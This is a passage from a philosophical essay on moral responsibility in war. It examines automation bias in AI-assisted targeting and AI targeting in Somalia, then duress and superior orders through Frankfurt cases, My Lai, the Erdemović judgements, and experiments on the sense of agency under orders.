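People can reasonably rely on a source that can't explain itself. A customs officer cannot ask a sniffer dog why it has stopped at a suitcase, but she can trust it if its record is good. That record means much less if the dog moves from an airport to a spice market. The officer can see that the setting has changed, but an operator may not realise that testers tried the weapon's software in a desert, or in summer, or on a different kind of truck.

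Miller's account of these systems suggests that knowing the weapon's targeting rule would help her. He argues that a computer cannot recognise moral innocence and can only follow some physical stand-in for it, such as a rule to shoot only at weapon-carrying bipeds in light blue uniforms with no other bipeds close by. An operator who knows this rule can foresee some of its mistakes, such as shooting a shepherd in a blue coat who is carrying a rifle, but she could not foresee them if she knew only that the software "identifies combatants". If her superiors have the rule and keep it from her, they are to blame for that part of her ignorance.

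However, Kahn and colleagues report that simplistic or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about artificial intelligence. They say the most effective designs make users check the system's output against independent evidence.

An operator who cannot see the system's reasons for a proposal therefore has less of an excuse than she might seem to. She can still foresee that the proposal may be wrong. She may have no way to check it, in which case approving it means taking a risk based on the system's record. But if she has an hour of video and a colleague who knows the district, she can check the proposal without knowing the system's reasons, and not knowing them is a poor excuse for failing to do so.

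### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which can lead people to act on bad advice or fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault of rejecting a machine's advice despite good evidence that it is reliable, and either fault can cause deaths.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023) give a 2003 example of the first in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. Failures in the Patriot missile's automated tracking and identification systems, which were supposed to distinguish friendly aircraft from enemy missiles and planes, contributed to two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn also blame an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings.

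On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter diving to attack them. The ship's computerised combat system, Aegis, tracked aircraft by radar. According to Kahn and colleagues, Aegis correctly identified the plane as a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress. The US Navy's inquiry gave a slightly different account, in which the system recorded the plane climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but crew members told the captain that it was descending and had sent a military one.

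On either account, the information that could have saved the passengers was on the ship, and distrusting the computer more would not have helped. The captain had only minutes and relied on his crew's reports, so he has a better excuse for the false belief than the people who misread their screens. Their excuse is fear and confusion, which made careful reading harder but not impossible.

Two accidents are too few to show how common each fault is, so researchers have run experiments. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants decided whether aircraft in pictures belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, they had 10 or 7 seconds for each of ten pictures, with the aircraft's features partly or entirely obscured. In most rounds, they then received advice, supposedly from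 either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was randomly right or wrong.

People with the least background in artificial intelligence had a 20 per cent chance of changing their answer after advice from the algorithm, compared with 25 per cent for those with a moderate background and 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Confidence in their own ability mattered too. Those who got every practice picture right changed their answers about 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got none right.

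Participants who changed their answers did not necessarily show automation bias, because the advice was often correct and following it was then right. They were also members of the public, and no lives were at stake. Military staff turned out to perform somewhat differently, although Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect this on such a simple task.

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared their results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They counted only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the algorithm's advice against a guide. The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice in 3.9 per cent of trials, compared with 9.0 per cent for the civilians.

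Those percentages understate the danger, because the total includes trials in which the advice was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for other differences between the groups, the predicted chance of following it was 8.3 per cent for a cadet and 18.2 per cent for a civilian. Cadets rejected good advice about as often as civilians did (44.4 and 45.1 per cent of trials), although some cadets may have done so because they were confident in their first answer.

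This is the best evidence here about people who may one day approve real targets, and it counts against the idea that a human in the loop inevitably becomes a rubber stamp. But the cadets were taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, without the fatigue of a long shift or a commander pressing them to finish the list. They had also done better in the practice rounds, and the two surveys were three years apart, so Kahn and colleagues cannot say whether military training made the difference. The experiment also could not detect people who overlook a danger because the machine gave no warning.

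Cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when told that the source of the advice had undergone "extensive testing and training", compared with 4.6 per cent when told that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is true, but it also means that a commander who exaggerates how well his software has been tested can foresee that his officers will question it less.

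Good performance can have a similar effect. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation bias errors with a consistently accurate system than with one whose accuracy varies. An operator who has just checked 300 proposals and found them all correct has good reason to trust the next one, and will probably look at it less closely.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the decision feel more serious. In their first experiment, 135 participants took part in a simulated drone mission after a reminder that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, marked with symbols for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to recall whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A humanoid robot agreed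 or disagreed with them at random, after which they answered again and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot told them that it could make mistakes and that the decision was theirs.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their identification 58.3 per cent of the time and reversed their decision about whether to kill 61.9 per cent of the time. Before hearing from it, they were right in 72.1 per cent of trials, but after it disagreed only 53.8 per cent of their answers were right, little better than chance.

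These alarming numbers are weak evidence of carelessness. Participants could not go back to the images, and nobody told them how accurate the robot was. On average, they rated their confidence in their first answers at only about 55 out of 100. A person that unsure has some reason to listen to a partner that seems to have seen the same thing, and participants who changed their minds had been less confident than those who did not. Holbrook and colleagues say the task was not meant to model how armed forces identify targets, but it does suggest that an operator's own uncertain judgement is a poor safeguard when she has nothing else to check the machine against.

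People may defer to a human adviser as readily as to a robot. In *Robots in the moral loop* (Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues, 2025), 62 US military cadets worked for three months in a simulated command centre, 41 with a robot adviser and 21 with a human one. The cadets then chose how to divide deaths between soldiers and civilians in an imaginary war. After their adviser urged them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 with a robot changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then urged them to protect civilians instead, 28 of those 30 changed it again.

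That experiment tested moral advice, which the cadets could not check against a correct answer, so it is weak evidence of whether they would catch a mistaken target. No group chose twice without advice, so some cadets might have changed their minds anyway. The most useful result is that the robot and the human had almost the same influence, so replacing the software with a confident colleague might not make an operator any more independent.

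Automation bias is not a full excuse. The cadets resisted most of the wrong advice that they could check, so an operator with time and evidence could usually have done the same. But a commander who knows that some reviewers will approve bad proposals can foresee that the review will miss errors, just as he can foresee the software's own errors. Kahn and colleagues argue that if an army's rules call for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from its leaders' decisions, not from the operator's bias.

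### Whether remote operators know that they are killing

Royakkers and Olsthoorn worried that abstract images could leave an operator with too little control over her decision. A bolder argument holds that remote operators are already so detached from killing that they fail the awareness condition. An operator thousands of kilometres away is in no danger and works at controls much like those of a video game. According to this argument, she comes to see the enemy as less than human and so does not feel the guilt that would otherwise restrain her, a process psychologists call moral disengagement. Its defenders quote a soldier who said that killing people was "like squashing an ant", and that afterwards you go and get some pizza. They conclude that nobody can reasonably hold the operator responsible for her decisions, because she is not fully aware of what they do to people.

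They expect this to get worse. Designers could spare operators stress by replacing video with abstract symbols, software could take over more of the moral judgement, and the pace of fighting could leave operators only monitoring a process. People who feel they have little control over an outcome are more likely to go along with something unethical.

There is also a good deal of evidence that drone operators don't feel they are playing a game. Unlike a bomber crew, which leaves soon after the strike, a drone crew may watch a man for days beforehand and stay overhead to see what the missile did to him. Studies of American Predator crews have found physical and emotional fatigue and growing tension at home. One operator described spending 12 hours at war and sitting down to dinner with his children 20 minutes after leaving work. The proposal to make the images more abstract is a response to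 this stress, and operators wouldn't need that protection if they really thought they were playing a game.

Suffering is imperfect evidence of foresight. Some of it may come from long shifts, and an operator who is horrified by a dead child on her screen may not have known beforehand that a child was there. Some operators may also be deeply affected while others are not. But being close to the victims does not guarantee moral engagement either. In a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq by the US Army Surgeon General's office, fewer than half agreed that they should show non-combatants dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought they should treat every civilian as an insurgent.

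The more basic problem is that the argument requires too much awareness. An operator can foresee that her act might kill someone without fully appreciating how serious that is. The man who talked about squashing an ant knew that he had killed people but seemed to lack concern for them. On Harman and Talbert's view, that lack of concern is a reason to blame him more. His training may still partly excuse him if it wore away a concern he once had, and the people who designed the training should answer for that.

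More abstract images would weaken an operator's awareness by hiding details of the target. If a house appears only as a red square, the operator still knows that the missile may kill whoever is inside, but she cannot see the washing on the line or the bicycle by the door. She can hardly be blamed for missing details that the designers removed. The defenders of the argument also imagine an army that tricks operators into thinking a real attack is a computer game. Those operators would fail the awareness condition completely, and the officers who deceived them would be responsible for every death.

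### Early AI targeting in Somalia

Laboratory experiments can't show what happens to civilians when an army starts using these tools. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, Shabibi (2026) looked to Somalia for evidence. Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used computer vision, software that detects objects in images and video, to help find targets. In December 2017, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson, it reached an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces. Shabibi compared Airwars' records of alleged American strikes in the two years before that date with those in the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

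| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the increase in strikes. If strikes had killed as many civilians on average as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60. The additional strikes account for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 came from a rise in the average number killed per strike.

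The comparison cannot show that Maven caused either change, and Shabibi names other possible causes. In March 2017, as The Intercept (2019) reported, President Trump designated parts of Somalia "areas of active hostilities", which lifted Obama-era rules requiring near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Officers lower in the chain of command could also now approve strikes, and the military made more use of private contractors. The rules changed nine months before Maven arrived, so the "before" period includes time under both the stricter and the looser rules.

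The records cover alleged strikes and minimum deaths, and the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, so nobody outside it can compare strikes that relied on Maven with strikes that did not. According to an article on Hiiraan Online, people who use Airwars' Somalia data without careful caveats can draw the wrong conclusions about trends. Shabibi's more cautious finding is that there is no evidence that introducing AI reduced harm. That is a fair reply to people who claim it did, though data this crude might not reveal a modest benefit.

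Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in which software worked correctly but still contributed to a mistake. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, about 300 metres from his compound. The ground commander called in an attack. Barakat, a survivor who lost an arm, said that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. Both friends died, and the US military rejected his claim of harm.

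If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it. He had little time and was protecting soldiers during a dangerous raid, so he may have had a justification or an excuse. Still, he could have foreseen that a car near a village might contain villagers without understanding computer vision.

### What commanders can now be expected to know

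Even in 2017, the newness of the technology would have been a weak excuse for a commander who had seen the test results. Bot Mutiny, citing Manson's book, reports that the first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in new terrain with uncertain conditions, and sometimes below 10 per cent. Those figures may not apply to Somalia, since the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. But they would have given a commander good reason to ask how well the software worked where he planned to use it.

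The excuse is much weaker now that automation bias is known outside psychology. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration on military AI that calls for training to reduce the bias. A commander in one of their armed forces can reasonably be expected to know that a person may approve a target without checking it properly.

He should also understand that faster targeting can lead to more mistakes. Kahn and colleagues report that an American corps using the Maven Smart System matched, with only 20 people, a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the Iraq war. That leaves far fewer people who might notice that a barracks has become a school. And if an army approves ten times as many targets with the same error rate, its commanders should expect ten times as many mistakes.

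A commander can be expected to know roughly how many of tomorrow's targets will be wrong, or to find out before he orders the strikes, even though he still can't be expected to know which ones. That requires somebody to record which strikes relied on software, investigate who they killed and send him the results. If he has never asked for such a record, his ignorance is culpable, like that of the pilot who skipped her check, except that he has had months rather than two minutes to correct it.

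## Free choice under orders and threats

A soldier can know exactly whom he is about to kill and still deserve little blame if refusing would have meant his own death. The freedom condition is meant to cover such cases. Because soldiers act under orders and face punishment if they disobey, we need to know how much freedom the condition requires.

### Being able to do otherwise

The condition requires that a person could choose whether to act. This is close to the principle of alternative possibilities, which holds that a person is morally responsible for what she did only if she could have done otherwise. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the free will debate usually took this principle for granted until about fifty years earlier. The principle explains why "I had no choice" sounds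 like an excuse, and it seems unfair to blame people for what they could not avoid.

Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, argued that the principle is false. His cases are about a man called Jones, but they work equally well with a soldier. Suppose a private has decided to shoot a prisoner. Before he does, an officer puts a pistol to his head and orders him to shoot the prisoner, and he does so. On Frankfurt's view, whether the threat excuses him depends on the part it played:

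- If the private is so stubborn that no threat could ever move him, the pistol made no difference and he is fully responsible.
- If the pistol terrified him so much that he forgot his decision and fired from fear alone, he is not responsible for the shooting, though he may be responsible for having decided on it earlier.
- If he would have given in to the threat, but actually fired to avenge a dead friend, he is as responsible as if the officer had never appeared.

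The vengeful private looks like a counterexample to the principle, because he would have shot the prisoner whatever he had decided. But a defender of the principle can reply that he could have refused and been shot. Frankfurt therefore changes the case. The officer has now secretly put a device in the private's brain that will make him decide to shoot if he is about to decide to spare the prisoner. The private decides to shoot on his own, and the device does nothing. He could not have done otherwise, yet everything happened just as it would have without the device, so it would be strange to excuse him because of the device.

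*Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* describes a common reply, known as the flicker of freedom. The device has to detect some early sign, such as a moment of hesitation, and the private could have shown that sign, so he had at least a slight alternative. John Martin Fischer, a philosopher who largely agrees with Frankfurt, answers that this alternative is too slight to matter, because an involuntary hesitation that sets off the device would not have been a choice to spare anyone.

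A more serious objection concerns how the device could predict the private's decision. If the early sign guarantees his decision, something earlier determined it, and people who think determinism rules out responsibility will not agree that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee his decision, he could still have spared the prisoner after showing it. Frankfurt anticipated part of this objection, arguing that any plausible account of decisions allows for causal links between their earlier and later stages, and that nothing need have determined the earliest stage. Philosophers still dispute the point, using examples with increasingly elaborate devices.

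We can judge real soldiers without settling whether Frankfurt's imagined device is possible. Either way, he seems right that pressure excuses a person only if it helps to explain what he did. He proposes that someone is not responsible for an act if he did it only because he could not have done otherwise. A camp guard who enjoys beating prisoners to death cannot excuse himself by pointing out that his commandant would have shot him for refusing. The guard will say that he was afraid, and Frankfurt admits that it can be very hard to tell which motive moved someone. It would help to know whether the guard ever did more than his orders required, or turned down a transfer.

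### Guidance control

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), Fischer and Mark Ravizza ask what kind of freedom a person needs to be responsible if she does not need alternatives. They imagine a learner driver who steers right in a car with dual controls. If she had tried to go any other way, her instructor would have taken over and steered right. The car could not have gone anywhere else, but she still guided it. They call this guidance control and think it is all the freedom that responsibility requires.

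A person has guidance control when she acts from her own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds to reasons. "Mechanism" here means only the way she came to act, such as ordinary deliberation, blind panic or the working of a device. To test whether it responds to reasons, we keep the mechanism the same and imagine giving her different reasons. She must recognise reasons, including moral ones, in a pattern that makes sense. If she sees that ten children in a house are a reason not to bomb it, she should see that twenty are too. She must also, in at least one possible situation, act on a good enough reason to do something else. The private with the idle device passes if his ordinary deliberation would have led him to hold fire on learning that the prisoner was his cousin, but he would have failed if the device had operated.

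The mechanism must also be her own. Fischer and Ravizza think people make it their own by taking responsibility for it, usually while growing up. A child comes to believe, on good evidence, that her choices affect the world and that others can fairly praise or blame her for them. If scientists had implanted a hatred in a soldier overnight, he would fail this requirement however intelligently he acted on it.

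Critics object that responding to reasons in one possible situation is not enough for responsibility. The philosopher Alfred Mele describes a man with agoraphobia who has not left his house for ten years, even for his daughter's wedding next door, but who would leave if the house caught fire. On Fischer and Ravizza's test, the mechanism behind his decision responds to reasons, so he can be responsible for missing the wedding. Similarly, a soldier might be so frightened of his sergeant that he would carry out any order except one to shoot his own brother. The fact that he would refuse that order hardly shows that he was free to refuse to shoot a stranger.

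Fischer and Ravizza reply that if a mechanism can react to one reason to do otherwise, it can react to any. They could add that a fire, or the sight of a brother, might give someone a burst of energy that counts as a different mechanism. But then we need a way to tell mechanisms apart, and they offer no general one. It seems better to require that a person would act on a reasonable range of reasons, and to let her responsibility vary with that range. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the ability to do otherwise also comes in degrees, and that any cutoff for when a threat becomes too strong to resist would be arbitrary.

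Determinism cannot help us tell an eager murderer from a man forced at gunpoint to kill, because it would excuse both equally. Some philosophers think the whole inquiry is pointless if determinism is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on compatibilism explains that determinism might mean that nobody can do otherwise, or that nobody is the ultimate source of her actions. Fischer and Ravizza designed guidance control to be compatible with determinism, but the two killers would be excused equally whether or not it is.

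### What removes choice and what makes it costly

Physical compulsion removes choice completely, but it hardly ever happens in war. If a stronger man squeezes a soldier's finger against the trigger, she is like Aristotle's man carried off by the wind, and she has not shot anyone.

Threats usually leave people a choice but make refusing worse for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on alternative possibilities describes a man called Keyne handing his wallet to a mugger. He could have refused in one sense, since his arm was under his control and he knew what refusing involved, but not in another, since no reasonable person would die for a wallet. Almost every threatened soldier could refuse in the first sense, so her excuse has to be that nobody could fairly expect her to accept the consequences of refusing. Whether that is true depends on what she must do to avoid them. A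 threat of death may excuse burning an empty barn, but the loss of a week's leave does not excuse burning one with people inside. Frankfurt's terrified private is different because he has stopped weighing reasons at all, which comes close to physical compulsion.

An order by itself does not take away a soldier's options. It gives her a reason to act, and the law normally requires her to obey a lawful order. An order usually also carries a threat of punishment, and it suggests that her superior knows something she doesn't. A gunner whose lieutenant tells her to shell a wood can reasonably assume that he has some evidence of the enemy there. If he has none, her excuse is ignorance, which falls under the awareness condition.

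Indoctrination leaves a person free to act on his beliefs but interferes with how he came to hold them. The philosopher Derk Pereboom raises this problem with four stories about Plum, who kills a man for selfish reasons. In the first, neuroscientists control Plum's reasoning from moment to moment. In the second, they programme him at the start of his life. In the third, a strict community trains him, and in the fourth, he is an ordinary person in a deterministic world. Pereboom sees no relevant difference between each story and the next, so he thinks Plum is not responsible in any of them. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he reports Fischer's answer that Plum has no mechanism of his own under moment-to-moment control, but may still have one if a designer only sets up the start of his life.

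Fischer's answer would keep most indoctrinated soldiers responsible, but ownership is an awkward test for them because it depends on how a person sees himself, which indoctrination can also shape. A young fanatic may be more certain than anyone that his killings are his own. A better test is whether he can still recognise a reason not to kill. If years of propaganda have left him unable to see why a captured child's life matters, the mechanism that produces his actions responds badly to moral reasons, even if he is proud of it.

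Social pressure is the weakest reason for saying that someone had no choice. In *Ordinary Men*, the historian Christopher Browning describes how Major Wilhelm Trapp told nearly 500 German policemen at Józefów, Poland, in July 1942 that they were going to shoot the town's Jewish women, children and old people. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen accepted. The men who stayed were free to leave, but some later said they had not wanted to look like cowards. Losing the respect of comrades matters, particularly to men who depend on each other, but it is trivial compared with the loss of about 1,500 lives.

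### Conscripts and child soldiers

A conscript serves because the state will punish him if he doesn't. This threat pushes him into the army more than it pushes him into each thing he does there. If his war is unjust and he fires at enemy soldiers, the threat of years in prison gives him a better excuse than a volunteer has, and McMahan counts duress among such soldiers' main excuses. But if an officer tells him to shoot prisoners and the penalty for refusing is prison, he should go to prison. Volunteers still have some excuses, since someone who enlisted to build flood defences did not agree to murder anyone.

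Child soldiers may face all these pressures at once, before they can understand what they are doing. The Rome Statute makes it a war crime to recruit children under 15 or use them to fight, and the ICC cannot try anyone for crimes committed before the age of 18. This age limit on prosecution does not show that a 17-year-old can never be to blame for a killing.

Abducted children who grow up are harder to judge. The Lord's Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel group, abducted Dominic Ongwen when he was about nine, and he rose to command a brigade. In 2021 the ICC convicted him of 61 crimes committed as an adult and sentenced him to 25 years. The judges rejected his plea of duress because he had not been under threat of imminent death or serious injury when he acted, and other members had escaped. They did reduce his sentence because he had been abducted. That seems a reasonable compromise. He could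 weigh reasons well enough to plan raids, but this does not show that he had learned to care about the victims.

### Superior orders and My Lai

After the Second World War, many defendants at Nuremberg said they had only obeyed orders. In 1950 the United Nations' International Law Commission set out the principles behind the trials. Under Principle IV, orders do not relieve a person of responsibility under international law "provided a moral choice was in fact possible to him". This proviso makes more sense if it refers to a choice that we could fairly expect a person to make. In the strict sense of "possible", even someone threatened by a robber could keep his wallet, so the proviso would almost never protect anyone.

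Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, an order relieves a soldier of criminal responsibility only if he had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. Threats come under a separate article on duress, so the statute treats what a soldier knew about an order separately from what he feared would happen if he refused it.

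On 16 March 1968, American soldiers killed several hundred unarmed villagers at My Lai in South Vietnam. Lieutenant William Calley said he had been obeying his captain, Ernest Medina. Medina denied ordering the killing of civilians, and a court martial acquitted him. Another court martial convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. The judge had told its members to consider whether a person of ordinary sense and understanding would have known that such an order was unlawful. Calley's lawyers argued on appeal for a standard that made more allowance for the least intelligent soldiers. The majority of the appeal court replied that this would not have helped him, since anybody would know that he must not kill infants and unarmed captives.

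Some soldiers at My Lai refused to take part. Robert Maples and James Dursi testified that they had refused when Calley told them to fire on villagers. The army did not prosecute either man for disobedience. Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, landed between American troops and a group of civilians, told his crew to shoot the Americans if they attacked, and arranged for other helicopters to fly the civilians out.

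Their refusals are good evidence that the others could have refused too, since they had much the same training and faced much the same penalties. According to Dursi, Paul Meadlo was crying as he shot people beside him. Meadlo evidently saw a powerful reason to stop, and Dursi's example suggests that the consequences of stopping were bearable. It does not prove that Meadlo could have borne them, since people differ in how well they resist pressure, but the order itself did not take away his choice.

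### The case of Dražen Erdemović

The men who refused orders at My Lai survived, but Dražen Erdemović had good reason to think that he would be killed if he refused. *Prosecutor v. Dražen Erdemović* (1997), the appeal judgement of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), sets out his account.

On 16 July 1995, days after the Bosnian Serb army captured Srebrenica, Erdemović and seven other members of his unit went to a farm near Pilica. He was 23 and had a wife and a baby son. They learned only when they arrived that buses were bringing Muslim men and boys for them to shoot. Erdemović refused. His superiors told him that if he felt sorry for the prisoners he could line up with them, and he had already seen a commander order the killing of a man who disobeyed. He joined the firing squad, which killed about 1,200 people in five hours. He thought he had shot about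 70 of them. He tried to save one man, who said he had rescued Serbs, but the commander at the farm, Brano Gojković, wanted no witnesses.

A lieutenant colonel then ordered the unit to kill about 500 more men in a public building in Pilica. Erdemović refused again, three comrades backed him, and this time he did not have to take part.

He pleaded guilty to a crime against humanity but insisted that he had been forced to commit it. The trial judges sentenced him to ten years in prison and declined to treat the threat as a mitigating factor because only he had testified to it. His lawyer complained that they had believed his confession on his word alone but not his reason for acting. According to IWPR, a news organisation that covered the tribunal, the defence saw no contradiction in accepting "moral responsibility" while pleading duress as a complete defence. There is no contradiction on the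 definition used here, because a person can be answerable for an act even if he has a very good defence.

The appeal judges split three to two. IWPR reported that the majority, Gabrielle McDonald, Lal Chand Vohrah and Haopei Li, held that duress cannot be a complete defence for a soldier who kills innocent people and can only reduce his sentence.

In their joint opinion, published by ICTY (1997), McDonald and Vohrah found no rule in customary international law on whether duress can excuse killing, because the tribunals that tried war criminals after 1945 had drawn on their own countries' law. National laws also conflicted. France excuses anyone who acts under a force he could not resist, and makes no exception for killing. Under German law, someone who does wrong to escape an otherwise unavoidable danger to his life acts "without culpability", unless people could fairly expect him to accept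 the danger. England, India and Malaysia do not allow the defence for murder. The Yugoslav code that had applied in Bosnia recognised "extreme necessity", but only if the harm done was no greater than the harm avoided and the person had no duty to face the danger.

With no common rule to apply, the two judges turned to policy. They argued that international criminal law exists above all to protect innocent people from armed men, so its ban on killing innocent people should allow no exceptions. They expected more courage of soldiers than of civilians, since soldiers accept the risk of death as part of their work. They thought a lighter sentence could be fair to a man who had acted in terror.

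Cassese (1997), in *Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Cassese*, replied that no special rule excluded killing from the defence of duress, so the ordinary conditions applied. The threat must be to life or limb, there must be no other way to avoid it, the crime must not be out of proportion to the threat, and the accused must not have brought the situation on himself. Cassese accepted that killing an innocent person would hardly ever be proportionate, but thought it might be if the victims would die whatever the accused did, because refusing would save nobody and add his death to theirs. He thought the law should require only what society can reasonably expect of people, not martyrdom.

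*Separate and Dissenting Opinion of Judge Stephen* (1997) reached a similar conclusion from English law. English law's refusal to excuse murder committed under threat developed from cases in which the accused put his own life before his victim's. An accused who cannot save the victim even by dying has no such choice, and Stephen saw no reason to extend the refusal to him.

The dissenters' argument relies on the fact that others would have shot the prisoners anyway. This fact does not show that a member of a firing squad causes no deaths, and Erdemović plainly caused about 70 deaths, but it is a better reason for sympathy. In Beckers's terms, refusing could have lowered the chance that he would be the killer but not the chance that the prisoners would die. If we required him to refuse, we would be asking him to give up his life, and to leave his son without a father, so that somebody else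 would shoot the prisoners.

But every man in the squad could have said the same, and if all eight had refused, they might have achieved something. The refusal at the public building shows how much a soldier's freedom can depend on his comrades, although it apparently did not save the 500 men inside, whom others killed.

The majority's rule is easier to defend as a rule for courts than as a judgement of Erdemović. Threats are easy to invent and hard to disprove, and a commander could give his men a defence by threatening all of them. But the prospect of prison years later will hardly deter a man who expects to die in the next minute. By allowing duress to reduce a killer's sentence, the majority also conceded that it makes him less to blame.

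Erdemović had guidance control. He argued with the order, looked for an exception and refused again when he had support, so he was clearly responding to reasons. He therefore meets the freedom condition and is responsible for the killings. But few of us can honestly say we would have chosen to die beside the prisoners, and he deserves far less blame than the men who threatened him.

The appeal judges also ruled that he had not understood his guilty plea, and sent the case back. He then pleaded guilty to a war crime. In March 1998, new trial judges accepted that he had faced a real risk of death and sentenced him to five years.

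Four months later, the states that negotiated the Rome Statute rejected the majority's rule. Article 31(1)(d) allows duress as a complete defence to any crime within the ICC's jurisdiction, including killing. The accused must have faced a threat of imminent death, or of continuing or imminent serious bodily harm, to himself or someone else. He must have acted necessarily and reasonably to avoid the threat, without intending to cause a greater harm than the one he sought to avoid. The threat must also have caused the crime, so Frankfurt's vengeful private could not use the defence.

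It is uncertain whether Erdemović could have used the duress defence in Article 31. Seventy deaths are a greater harm than his own death, or than three deaths if we include his wife and son. But if we count only the deaths that his refusal would have prevented, he did no greater harm. Article 31 does not specify which comparison to make.

### How it feels to follow orders

In the 1960s, the psychologist Stanley Milgram found that 65 per cent of his volunteers gave a stranger what they believed were dangerous electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. People who obey such orders often say afterwards that they did not feel responsible. They have an obvious motive to say this, so researchers have looked for a measure that is harder to fake.

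In *Coercion Changes the Sense of Agency in the Human Brain*, Caspar, Christensen and colleagues (2016) used people's perception of time to measure their sense of agency, the feeling of controlling what they do and bring about. The gap between a movement and its effect seems shorter when the movement is voluntary than when it is involuntary, so psychologists take a longer estimate of the gap as a sign of a weaker sense of agency.

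The analysis of the first experiment covered 58 women who had taken turns as "agent" and "victim". On each of 60 trials, the agent could earn five pence by harming her partner. In one group the harm was taking the partner's money, and in the other it was giving her a painful shock. In one condition the agent chose freely, and in another the experimenter stood beside her and told her what to do. A tone followed each key press after 200, 500 or 800 milliseconds, and the agent estimated the delay. Estimates averaged 370 milliseconds when agents chose freely and 437 when they obeyed orders. The estimates under orders were about the same as when the experimenter pushed the agent's finger down on the key.

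A second experiment, with 20 women, found the same pattern. The women rated themselves 87 per cent responsible when they chose freely, 35 per cent when they obeyed and 18 per cent when the experimenter moved their finger. Their brains also responded less strongly to the tone when they acted under orders.

Caspar, Lo Bue and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of military training on the sense of agency*, repeated the shock experiment with Belgian soldiers. They first compared 38 first-year officer cadets with 39 civilian students, all men. The students felt less agency under orders, as before. The cadets showed no reliable difference, because their sense of agency was already low when they chose freely. Having an officer in uniform give the orders, rather than a civilian scientist, did not change the results.

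They then tested 28 new first-year cadets, 30 senior cadets with about five years' training and 27 privates with similar lengths of service. Only the senior cadets felt more agency when they chose freely than when they followed orders. Caspar and colleagues suggest that learning to follow orders weakens the sense of agency even in free choices, and that training officers to answer for their decisions restores it. This is plausible but uncertain, because the study compared different people instead of following the same people through their careers. The groups also differ in education, since senior cadets have master's degrees and privates need only an elementary school certificate.

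A later brain-imaging study, *Neural correlates of the sense of agency (2025)*, again found a weaker sense of agency under orders, but no significant difference between civilians and officer cadets in the neural basis of that sense. The study included only 24 civilians and 19 cadets, according to Neuroscience News' *Obeying Orders Lowers Moral Responsibility Perception in the Brain*. With so few participants, it could easily have missed a small difference.

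No participant in these experiments faced the kind of constraint that Erdemović did. Ethical rules forbid researchers to threaten participants, so "coercion" here meant only that somebody gave an instruction. Those who obeyed may sincerely have felt like instruments, but they could have walked out at any time, as three participants in the 2020 study did.

A person's feeling of control doesn't always match their ability to act differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Fred, who feels that he can resist a cigarette but can't, and his sister Fanny, who feels that she can't but could with a little effort. A soldier who tells himself that he has no choice may, like Fanny, be able to act differently.

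Findings about commanders make it even harder to treat the sense of agency as a measure of responsibility. In *Only giving orders?*, Caspar, Cleeremans and Haggard (2018) had volunteers play commander, agent and victim, and found that both commanders and the agents who obeyed them had a reduced sense of agency. If responsibility depended on this feeling, an army could reduce the total responsibility for a killing by adding another link to the chain of command.

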